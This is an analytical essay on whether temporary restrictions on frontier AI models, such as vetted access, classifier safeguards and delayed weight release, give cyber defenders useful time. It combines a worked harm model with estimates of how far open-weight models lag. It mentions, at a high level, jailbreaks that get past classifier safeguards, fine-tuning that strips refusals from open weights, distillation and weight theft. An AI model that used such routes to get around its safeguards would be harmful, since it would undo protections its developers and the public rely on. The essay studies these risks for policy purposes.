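# Whether temporary restrictions on frontier AI capabilities buy useful time

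## What is restricted, and how a restriction is meant to buy time

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. The companies that build these models, and occasionally governments, sometimes temporarily limit who can use them. They keep a model on their own servers, give access only to organisations they have vetted, or delay its release by weeks or months. A restriction here means any temporary limit of this kind.

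Developers usually restrict a capability to give defenders a head start. A model that finds software flaws is as useful to the people who fix them as to attackers. By giving defenders access first, a developer hopes they will fix the most urgent flaws before everyone else can search for them in the same way. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, gave this reason in April 2026 when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the company's warning that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate" and thought that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

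### Weights, and why publishing them is final

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, plus some code to run it. Training sets the weights, which determine what the model produces from a given input. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights are free to download, so that anyone with enough hardware can run and alter it. A closed model runs only on servers that its developer controls or authorises. Customers send it requests through a website or an API (an interface through which one program calls another) but don't receive the weights.

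A developer keeps a good deal of control over a model it hosts. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to risk, notes that a host can monitor and cap usage, spot odd activity, cut off an account, investigate abuse, shut the model down, or update its safeguards (the refusals, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful acts). The developer loses all of these controls over any copy of the weights that someone downloads. Whoever holds that copy can remove the refusals, compress the model to run on cheaper hardware, and share the result without the developer knowing.

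The US government used the last of those levers on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models the company had released three days earlier. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic understood the government's concern to be a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards, and considered the problem narrow. *Statement on the US government directive* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the notice in which Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Access was later restored. Such an order would have done little to restrict a model file already on private machines around the world.

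*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also contrasts closed models, which a developer can patch or withdraw after discovering a hazard, with open-weight models, which spread quickly and irreversibly. Users have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models (trained them further on a small set of examples) specifically to disable their safeguards. Developers can try to make the weights resistant to such tampering before release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, skilled users can often reverse these changes, filtering harmful topics out of the training data may hold up better, and the techniques as a whole are immature.

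Open weights also allow private use, adaptation to neglected languages and independent auditing, and they reduce dependence on a handful of companies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* acknowledges all of these benefits, though it argues against open release at the frontier. A restriction delays these benefits along with the harm.

### Seven models

Most of the recent evidence concerns these models, all from 2026:

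- Claude Mythos Preview is a closed Anthropic model with exceptional skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, which the company opened on 7 April to selected partners only.
- Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* announced on 9 June, is a closed model of the same class for general use, with safeguards.
- Claude Mythos 5, from the same announcement, is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, for vetted partners.
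- GPT-5.5 is a closed OpenAI model, on general release since April with what the company described, in Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is out with expanded cybersecurity safeguards* (2026), as its strongest safeguards to date.
- GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which according to Dataconomy gave it to paying subscribers on 13 June and published the weights afterwards.
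- GLM-5.3 is Z.ai's August successor, also open-weight and much stronger at cyberattack tasks.
- Kimi K3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI; at its launch on 16 July it was, by the account in Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026), the largest such model available, with 2.7 trillion parameters.

### Three kinds of restriction

The mildest restriction is to withhold the weights and sell access. Anyone can then use the model, but on the developer's terms, and the developer can restrict particular abilities. Fable 5 works this way. Separate AI systems, which Anthropic calls classifiers, check requests for signs of cyberattack, dangerous biology or chemistry, or attempts to copy the model. If a classifier flags a request, it goes to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company said this happened in fewer than 5%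 of sessions.

Such safeguards hold only as long as nobody finds a reliable jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past them. More than 1,000 hours of testing under an outside bounty programme found no universal jailbreak. But the UK's AI Security Institute had already made progress towards one in brief initial testing, and Anthropic thinks complete prevention is probably impossible. Its stated goal is to make jailbreaks slow and difficult enough that it can catch them before anybody uses them at scale.

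Vetted access is narrower, because only organisations that the developer has checked can use the model, usually for defensive work. Anthropic's version is called Project Glasswing. OpenAI grants access in tiers, which its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates with a publicly known flaw in a widely used web framework. Ordinary GPT-5.5 declines to write a working attack on the flaw. For a vetted defender, GPT-5.5 writes and documents the attack but will not aim it at a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is available to a smaller group under closer checks, builds the live-target attack too. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5, so the tiers differ mainly in which requests the model will accept.

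A delayed release restricts access until a set date instead of limiting it to selected users. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it withheld the weights for two weeks of further safety evaluation, as TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reported. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes the delay to cybersecurity risk, and Z.ai acknowledges on the model's page, *GLM-5.3*, that its cyber ability "developed faster than we expected". A gap between launch and the release of weights is not always a precaution, because companies also have commercial reasons to sell a model before giving it away. GLM-5.2 reached paying customers before its weights came out, and The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* describes a similar interval for Kimi K3.

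Developers combine these measures. In a staged release, they publish a model in steps, from weaker to stronger versions or from few users to many. Anthropic went from a restricted Mythos Preview to a public, safeguarded Fable 5 in nine weeks. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) contrasts this turnaround with the company's earlier view that no existing safeguards were sufficient.

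Unlike a pause in training, which delays a capability for everyone, including defenders, a restriction lets some people use a capability that already exists. Its benefit depends entirely on whether those people are the ones who can improve defenses, and whether they do so.

### How a window closes

The window is the time between a capability's first restricted use and the day anyone can run a comparable open-weight model. Several things can end the window, or let some people get around the restriction before it ends.

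A rival laboratory may reach the same level. If the rival's model is also closed, the window technically stays open, but the first developer no longer decides who gets the capability. Access now depends on whichever company has the looser terms.

An open-weight developer may match the restricted capability, and the restriction then no longer buys any time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag between the best closed model and the best open-weight one at about four months for general ability and six to seven for cyber tasks. A developer can catch up without building a new model from scratch. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share one base model, and *GLM-5.3* attributes all of the newer model's gains to post-training, the later phase in which a developer refines an existing model. GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on tests of exploitation.

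Distillation is a shortcut to the same end. A developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher", gaining part of the teacher's ability without its weights. Anthropic reported large-scale attempts to distill Claude, and one of Fable 5's classifiers is meant to hinder them. Distillation needs many outputs, which are much harder to collect when access is vetted than when the model is on general sale.

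The remaining two routes are illicit. Thieves may copy the weights from the developer's servers, which gives them everything a public download would. Or someone with legitimate access may resell it or lose control of the account. Resale is less serious than theft of the weights, because the model still runs on the developer's machines and the developer can cut the buyer off once it notices. These risks are one reason the most capable models come with security conditions. OpenAI requires vetted users to use phishing-resistant logins, and Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days so that it can look for attacks spread over many requests.

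A theft or a resold account may stay secret for a long time, whereas the release of an open-weight model is public. A window therefore closes no later than the date a comparable open-weight model is released, though some attackers may have had the capability earlier.

### The falling price of a fixed capability

How many attackers and defenders can use a freely downloadable model depends on what it costs to run. GLM-5.3, for example, has 753 billion parameters, so even at one byte per parameter its weights take up roughly 750 gigabytes of memory, and most people would have to rent the hardware.

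That cost drops quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it falls 13-fold each year. For example, in January 2025 an OpenAI model could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The decline is fastest when a level of performance is new, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to less than fivefold a year two years later. A restriction would be in force during the early months, when the cost is falling fastest.

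Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a five- to tenfold annual fall in cost. It measured the cost of running a whole test, which accounts for models that are cheap per word but use many more words. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) built price indices from more than 21,000 posted prices. Its main index fell by only about 40% a year, and the data did not establish any quality-adjusted decline in the price per completed task. Breaking into a network is a long job with many failed attempts, so it is closer to Zhu's completed task than to an exam question, and the 13-fold figure probably overstates how fast attacks get cheaper.

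### From a flaw to an installed fix

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use, and an exploit is a working attack that uses it. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit takes skill. In remarks that Willison transcribed, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described Mythos Preview combining three, four or five vulnerabilities, each of little use alone, into one sophisticated attack.

Defenders have more steps to complete. Somebody finds the flaw, confirms that it is real and reports it, normally in private, to the maintainers, who look after the code. The maintainers judge how serious it is, then write, test and publish a fix. Everybody who runs the software then has to install it. A flaw that attackers are using before a fix exists is called a zero-day.

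A flaw that Mythos Preview found in the operating system OpenBSD shows the sequence. It let a stranger crash any server running OpenBSD by sending a couple of pieces of data. Anthropic's researchers told the maintainers, who published a patch on 25 March 2026, about two weeks before the company made the flaw public. Willison looked up the change and found that it added one check on incoming network packets to code about 27 years old. Carlini said that after the patches nobody running the software was vulnerable any more, but that is true only of those who had installed them.

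Much of the danger comes between a fix's publication and its installation, an interval called the patch gap. Attackers can compare the new code with the old to find the flaw, then exploit it on machines that haven't been updated. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn public Firefox fixes that had not yet shipped to users into working exploits for about $1,000 each. According to OpenAI, while a fix rolls out, defenders can use firewall rules and configuration changes to block the likely lines of attack, and monitoring tools to look for signs that someone is already exploiting the flaw.

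A powerful model most obviously speeds up the first step, discovery. It speeds up the later steps only as much as people can keep up with its output. In the spring of 2026, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, was already spending hours a day on security reports, many of them very good. A restriction that leads to many more discoveries can leave maintainers with a larger backlog when it ends.

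### What is in dispute

The debate over restrictions is mostly about three questions. The first is how long the window lasts, which depends on which test decides that an open-weight model is "comparable" and on how much leaks out early. The second is what defenders do during the window. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found little evidence on whether measures to make society more resilient to AI risks work, and many of the measures were at an early stage. The third is whether restrictions reduce the total harm or only delay it by a few months.

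## When a delay reduces harm and when it only postpones it, in theory

Suppose a company withholds a model for five months, nobody repairs anything in that time, and a comparable model then appears for anyone to download. The attacks that would have happened in April happen in September instead. The restriction has postponed the harm without preventing any of it. A delay reduces total harm only if something changes in the meantime to make the later attacks fewer or less damaging. A small mathematical model, using illustrative numbers that do not come from any real system, can show how much has to change.

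### A worked model

Let V₀ be the number of flaws that a new AI model could find and exploit on the day selected defenders first get it, and let W be the length of the window in months. If the defenders continuously remove the remaining flaws at a constant proportional rate r per month, V₀·e^(−rW) flaws are left when the window ends.

A comparable open-weight model then comes out and the attacks begin. Each month they do harm equal to k times the number of flaws left, where k stands for how many attackers there are and how much damage they do with each flaw. Defenders go on repairing, and the stock now shrinks at a rate c. Adding up the harm over all the following months gives:

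total harm = (k·V₀/c) · e^(−rW)

With no restriction, W is zero and the total is k·V₀/c. If there is a restriction but nobody repairs anything during it, r is zero and the total is the same, but it comes W months later. People who say that delay only postpones risk are describing this case.

If defenders remove flaws at a rate (r) of 0.10 a month, a five-month window (W) cuts total harm by 39% and an 18-month window cuts it by 83%. At a rate of 0.01, the same windows cut harm by 5% and 16%. Five months of quick repair therefore prevents more than twice as much harm as 18 months of slow repair. The reduction depends only on the product of r and W, so doubling the speed of repair has the same effect as doubling the window. A developer whose rivals decide when the window closes can still speed up repair.

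Doubling c, the rate of repair after general release, halves total harm without any restriction. At r = 0.10, a window would have to last about seven months to halve it.

### What the simple version leaves out

In this model a restriction can be useless but never harmful. With a few more realistic assumptions, it can also do harm.

Programmers keep writing new code, which brings new flaws. Say there are 100 flaws at the start and four more arrive each month. At r = 0.10, about 76 remain after five months, compared with 61 if nobody had added any. At r = 0.01, the number grows to 115, so the world is more exposed when the window closes than when it opened. The repairs still help, because removing a flaw, old or new, before general release prevents the harm it would have caused. Defenders can also run the restricted model on new code before shipping it, which slows the inflow.

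The patch gap also shortens the useful part of the window. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), a game-theoretic study of release timing, uses 63 days as the average time to remedy a flaw. If every fix takes two months to reach users, only those published in the first three months of a five-month window are in place when it closes, and the share of harm prevented falls from 39% to about 26%. For an 18-month window, it falls only from 83% to 80%.

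In their game, attackers can also work backwards from a published fix to an exploit. Their reliance on this route peaked at 54% when there were two flaws and users installed fixes slowly, and it disappeared when fixes reached everybody within about two weeks. Attackers don't need the restricted model for this, so publishing a burst of fixes can cause some harm during the window.

The number of attackers may also grow during a delay. As running costs fall, a comparable open model released later may be affordable to more people from its first day. If k grows by 5% a month, and repairs after release outpace that growth, a five-month window at r = 0.10 cuts harm by 22%. At r = 0.01 the same window raises total harm by 22%, because nearly all of the flaws remain and more attackers can exploit them. Cheaper models also help defenders, which may offset some of the added harm.

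Early access also reaches only some defenders. If the chosen organisations maintain half of the vulnerable software, even an endless window cannot cut harm by more than half. The table shows the change in total harm under each of these assumptions alone, compared with no restriction.

| Assumption | r = 0.10, 5 months | r = 0.10, 18 months | r = 0.01, 5 months | r = 0.01, 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
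| Simple model | −39% | −83% | −5% | −16% |
| Fixes take two months to install | −26% | −80% | −3% | −15% |
| Early users can repair only half the flaws | −20% | −42% | −2% | −8% |
| Attackers increase by 5% a month | −22% | −59% | +22% | +105% |

Such a table doesn't work for irreversible harm, because the total is the wrong measure when a single attack could be a catastrophe. Suppose the flaws would lead to five catastrophic attacks on average. Cutting that average by 39% lowers the chance of at least one only from 99% to 95%. If the average was 0.1, the same cut lowers the chance from 9.5% to 5.9%. A window therefore reduces the chance of a catastrophe proportionally more when that chance was already low.

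Postponing harm can have some value even if nobody repairs anything in the meantime. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical comparison of release policies, discounts future harm at 35% a year, a high rate chosen for illustration. At that rate, delaying all harm by five months makes it count about 14% less. Someone who gives future and present harm equal weight would see no gain.

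### Who is delayed

In the worked model, all attackers get the capability on the same day. Commey drops this assumption and asks how soon each group would find a substitute for the restricted model. Spies and well-funded criminals can try theft, distillation or resold accounts, options that a small hospital or a volunteer maintainer usually lacks. If sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders, the restriction holds back the defenders for longer.

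In one of the paper's examples, attackers find a substitute after six months on average and defenders after two years. A year into the restriction, 86% of the attackers would have one, compared with 39% of the defenders. Releasing the weights at the start would therefore have given something new to 14% of the attackers and 61% of the defenders. Release adds more to the defenders' side if the model is equally useful to both groups, but slightly more to the attackers' side if it is five times as useful for attack.

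A restriction works best against opportunistic attackers. They would never look for a substitute, so releasing the model gives them nearly its full benefit. Even if a policy fails to delay a foreign intelligence agency, it can still prevent a good deal of harm from everyone else.

Commey also gives the probability that a head start produces any protection, which requires a defender to deploy it before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at a rate μ and attackers find substitutes at a rate λ, the probability for a window of length τ is μ/(μ+λ) · (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ)). If defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months, a one-year window succeeds only 11% of the time, and extending it indefinitely barely improves the odds. In the paper's more optimistic baseline, defenders need about five months and attackers about a year. A five-month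 window then succeeds 55% of the time, and an 18-month window 72%.

The paper compares four policies: permanent control of the model, a head start for defenders, release of the weights with safeguards, and release with hardly any. Its most useful finding is that no policy was best in all 2,048 combinations of assumptions tested. Release with safeguards was best in 44% of them and the defenders' head start in 31%. These percentages count cases without weighting them by likelihood, and they depend heavily on the range of assumptions. Permanent control was best in 8% of cases in a narrow range and 32% in a wide one. Nobody has measured most of the inputs, including how long either group needs to find a substitute.

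*The Oracle's Gambit* starts from different assumptions and supports a head start for defenders more firmly. Because defenders have more steps to complete than attackers, giving both sides the same better model speeds up attackers more overall. Landolt and colleagues simulated this for successive models from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview. Releasing each model to both sides at once raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and left defenders barely better off. Giving defenders Mythos Preview 24 weeks early brought the frequency back down to 0.27.

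The 24-week (168-day) window was the best in the simulation, but it should not be read as advice. Five simulated experts, all run on GPT-5.1, estimated each side's success rates from benchmark results. The researchers chose the penalty for delay themselves, and with one flaw instead of two, the best window was 12 weeks. They also assumed that attackers stay a full generation behind until the developer decides otherwise. The game leaves out leaks and rival models, which Commey's results depend on. When the researchers varied the experts' estimates, a head start of some length was still the best choice in 80–95% of runs.

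### A single delay and a lead that renews itself

The calculations so far concern one model and one window. But developers release a stronger model every few months, and each one can find flaws that the last one missed. Defenders might therefore always be one model ahead.

In a hypothetical case, ten generations of models each expose a new stock of flaws of the same size, and defenders repair them at r = 0.10. If a developer restricts only the first generation for five months, harm from that generation falls by 39%, but total harm falls by about 4%. If defenders get every generation five months early, total harm falls by 39%. Doing this takes ten times the work, however, and r will drop if the next model arrives before maintainers have dealt with the last one's findings.

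*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) examines whether leaders can stay ahead. Training a model to a fixed standard gets cheaper as chips and algorithms improve. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. As a result, more and more people can afford a given level of performance, which is called the *access effect*. But the same improvements also let the biggest spenders get more for their money, which is called the *performance effect*. Both terms come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020).

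Together, the two effects mean that a dangerous ability appears first at a large developer, then at mid-sized companies and finally among individuals. By then the large developer has a better model, which it could use to find flaws before people with weaker models do. The largest developers have also increased their spending faster than others and kept their best methods secret, which widens the gap. Publishing weights immediately closes the gap for anyone with the hardware to run them.

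Pilz and colleagues point out that leading developers' advantage shrinks as performance approaches a ceiling. Software that reads handwritten digits has been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so even the richest company can hardly do better than a student. A brief from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy (MIT IDE, 2026) argues that models trained on modest budgets could approach the best ones more generally, as each extra dollar of computing buys less improvement. Even then, a large developer could run many more copies of its model, which helps if the task is to search a lot of code.

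A capability ceiling need not harm defenders. A program has a finite number of flaws, and if defenders have already fixed those that the best possible model could find, attackers gain little from catching up. The danger is that everyone reaches the ceiling while many of those flaws remain unfixed. Even a lasting lead helps defenders little where attack is inherently easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues give the example of toxic agents, where a very good protein model may not easily find a cure for an agent that a somewhat weaker model helped design.

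### Adaptation buffers

In April 2025, policy researcher Helen Toner named the window that a delay creates and explained its purpose in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models away from terrorists through chip tracking, tight security for weights and technical safeguards. Toner agreed that the danger was real but rejected the idea of keeping such models out of reach indefinitely.

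The argument depends on whether a government wants to watch the most advanced systems or stop anyone from having a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. To watch the most advanced systems, it can concentrate on a few huge computing clusters, because those will always be expensive. But a fixed ability gets cheaper to build every year, so controls on it would become both more invasive and less effective. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to worry about the traces in ordinary soil.

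Toner therefore treats the gap between the best models and the widely available ones as an *adaptation buffer*, a limited period in which society knows what is coming and can prepare. Developers can make the buffer end later by keeping frontier models closed for a while, which Toner supports. Researchers can also make it start earlier by forecasting a dangerous ability before any model has it. Forecasting requires no restriction, and in the worked model it adds months to W just as a later release would, provided that people act on the forecast.

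Much of this preparation doesn't require the restricted model either. Toner's suggestions include training the operators of critical infrastructure, planning for recovery after large attacks, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts such measures by the point at which they interrupt the harm. For example, an attacker might use AI to write convincing emails that trick employees into giving up passwords. A company can make the employees' addresses harder to find (avoidance), train them to spot the emails (defence), or plant misleading documents on its servers so that stolen files are worth less (remedy). In the worked model, all of these reduce k because they lower the harm from flaws that nobody has fixed.

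Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as whatever reduces harm from a given spread of AI, as distinct from efforts to limit that spread. They want both, and recommend staged release because it gives society more time. But they note that society took decades to act against smoking after people understood its effects. Some harms could cause lasting damage before any adaptation happens.

Toner's case depends on r being well above zero, and she acknowledges that it may not be. Several new threats could arrive together. Infrastructure operators might find their systems too hard to overhaul. Somebody might discover a technique that makes models already on people's computers much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without warning. Toner still thinks effort is better spent making the most of each buffer than trying to make it permanent.

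### Whether the weakness can be fixed

Even a long delay does not help if there is no fix to make. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set out the conditions under which publishing dangerous research helps defenders more than attackers. They were writing about research papers and code, but the same conditions determine how much defenders could do with early access.

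The effect on attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Attackers gain most if they are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it themselves. The effect on defenders depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to spread.

Software does well on these tests. Programmers can often fix a flaw within weeks, the fix removes it completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Flaws in other fields are harder to fix. When a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building. For some viruses, every attempt to develop a vaccine has failed. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI misuse would often be hard to fix too, because it exploits ordinary social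 habits. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone, and a software update can't stop people from trusting a familiar voice.

The case for a short restriction is therefore strongest for the abilities that are easiest to defend against. For a model that finds coding errors, r could be high if enough people fix them. A few months may change almost nothing for a model that imitates voices or designs pathogens, so the argument for restricting it has to rely on a much longer restriction.

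Even in software, r depends on people. Aspen Digital, the Aspen Institute's technology policy programme, reviewed the first few months after Mythos Preview and concluded that finding flaws was no longer the hard part. Several maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't write fixes fast enough.

### Resilience instead of restriction

If W is short and hard to extend, governments might do better to focus on r and c. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue for this in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms that have not yet happened, burdens people who are not responsible for those harms, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. Restrictions on what AI companies may release can do all three.

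They expect such restrictions to grow. They estimate that open models are at most a few months behind, so a government serious about stopping the spread would have to restrict open weights, then ordinary paid access, and perhaps the movement of researchers. It would have to do the same for the next powerful technology. They recall that the US government once treated encryption software as a controlled export and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Encryption later became the basis of online banking and shopping.

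Kapoor and Narayanan also consider restriction brittle because it depends on a single barrier. If someone finds a much cheaper way to train models, the barrier fails for every capability at once, and a society that relied on it will not have fixed its vulnerabilities. They prefer to pay for security testing in schools, hospitals and power grids, and to reward people who report flaws. As a precedent, they cite automated bug-finding software, which has outperformed unaided humans for years. Anyone could download it, and defenders came to use it routinely.

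This argument assumes that W cannot be made much longer without unacceptable tradeoffs, which is plausible for software, and that governments will spend the money. The essay itself gives reason to doubt the second assumption, since it describes the US federal government as poor at the patient, many-sided work that resilience requires. A government that can neither hold back a capability nor prepare for it gains nothing from choosing the strategy that is better in principle.

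Resilience and a short restriction are also less opposed than they appear in the debate. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that voluntary testing before release could give defenders useful time, and that limiting access might help in the short run. On the other side, *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on governing open-weight models, urges societies to prepare now, while threats are still fairly limited, but says this should reinforce the governance of models rather than replace it. The remaining disagreement is over whether a temporary restriction would stay temporary.

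One way to keep a restriction temporary is to say in advance what will end it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes judging a release partly by how much harm society can absorb at the time, so a model too dangerous to publish one year might be acceptable the next. It notes that open weights also help defenders directly, but that overall risk falls only if defenders adapt faster than open models improve and reach attackers. Commey would tie a head start to milestones such as tested fixes and protected systems. A developer that restricts a model until a fixed date, without such milestones, may find on that date that r was close to zero.

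### The claim that the debate is moot

The most dismissive view holds that open models have already caught up. In June 2026, the security writer Tom Uren called keeping dangerous models from bad actors an "unwinnable battle" in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026). Uren thinks governments should tighten their own security and prepare for a world in which everyone has a Mythos-level model on their desk.

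This requires W to be close to zero for the abilities that matter, and Uren's evidence doesn't quite show that. An independent evaluation found that Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model released in January, competed well with the best closed models of the time on structured security tasks. It was weaker at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the abilities Anthropic was restricting. Uren also describes a hacker of modest skill who broke into at least 14 companies using two older closed models. That case is good evidence that everyday hacking no longer needs a frontier model, but it provides little evidence about the flaws that only a frontier model can find.

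Uren may well be right that the battle is unwinnable in the long run, but a restriction that is bound to end can still be worth having, as the 39% in the worked model shows. The debate would be moot only if the window were so short, or repairs so slow, that the window's length multiplied by the repair rate was negligible.

Shevlane and Dafoe respond to the related argument that restraint by one developer is pointless because another will soon publish the same thing. They reply that each researcher should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If everybody uses everybody else as an excuse, a field that could have waited together never does. This is a good reason to seek common rules, but it is less help to a developer deciding alone when a competitor in another country has no intention of following them. That developer's delay gives defenders only until the competitor's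 release, so its value depends on how many flaws they can remove by then.

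## Measurements of how far open-weight models trail the frontier

The worked model treats the length of the window, W, as known. A developer restricting a real AI system has to guess it, usually from the lag, which is the number of months by which the best open-weight model has recently trailed the best closed one. Estimates of the lag published since October 2025 range from about two months to about ten. Most of that spread comes from the choice of tests and dates, with fairly little due to disagreement about how good the models are.

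### How to compute a lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures lag as the number of days between a closed model first reaching an open model's test score and the release of the open model's weights. On a general index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September 2026, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so the lag was 64 days.

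By 3 December the lag was 93 days, though neither model had changed. An open model falls one day further behind every day until a better open model replaces it. The lag on the day of a release is therefore a low point, and the average lag over many days will be longer.

A lag also doesn't measure the distance to the best closed model. On 3 December that was Claude Fable 5.2, with a score of 368, and nobody knows when an open model will match it. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis by the team behind the WeirdML coding benchmark, distinguishes the age of the closed models that today's open models match (a backward-looking measure) from the time open models will take to match today's closed models (a forward-looking one). A developer deciding on a restriction needs the forward-looking measure, but only the backward-looking one is available. Using a measured lag as W assumes that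 the next catch-up will take about as long as the last.

### General ability

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one index. In October 2025, it estimated that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months since January 2023. For 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found a lag of four months. The average gap in score was 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

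The four-month figure depends on a lenient rule. Epoch repeatedly resampled the benchmark scores, recalculated the index each time, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of the resamples. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, slightly below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro from the previous November, but it counts as having caught up because the two models' uncertainty ranges mostly overlap. Four months is therefore roughly how long it takes until a tie can no longer be ruled out. Noisier scores shorten this lag, because they make it harder to show that any closed model is better. If the open model's central estimate has to be higher, the average lag grows to six months, which is closer to a best guess.

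The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated a longer lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It borrowed a method from school testing called item response theory, which estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

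CAISI fitted this formula to results from five fields, weighting each equally. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, it looked level with models about two months old.

The individual scores show where the difference comes from. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on a set of public mathematics problems (97% to 92%) but lower on a private test of rewriting programs in another language (44% to 60%). CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it did not pick them to make the model look bad.

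*How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks. It set a series of score thresholds for each benchmark and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each threshold. The recent lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, probably because open-model developers train on public test questions, or very similar tasks, more than closed developers do.

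The figure from private benchmarks may overstate the gap somewhat. To keep the questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions can be slightly faulty. Some closed developers have also had access to supposedly private questions. But the authors suspect that the gap on real work is larger than on any benchmark, because closed developers have more business customers to learn from.

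*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), written for the analyst firm SemiAnalysis, tracks how long open models took to pass the closed model that opened each era of development. By this measure, the lag was 8.5 months for reasoning models, an era that began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. In the agent era that followed, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six.

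The WeirdML team also used o1-preview as an example and measured a lag of 4.3 months, ending in January 2025, when DeepSeek R1 crossed several of the same thresholds. Cloutier and colleagues used a later endpoint, when an updated R1 matched o1-preview's combined score from several tests. Neither choice is a mistake, but a planner who relied on the second would expect a window about twice as long.

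### Cyber ability

General scores are a poor guide for judging a restriction aimed at hacking, so specialised tests matter more. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail the frontier in cyber capabilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these tasks as the best models released four months before it.

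The other kind of test was a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to break into by itself. The main one has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps, roughly 20 hours of work for a human expert. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even at release.

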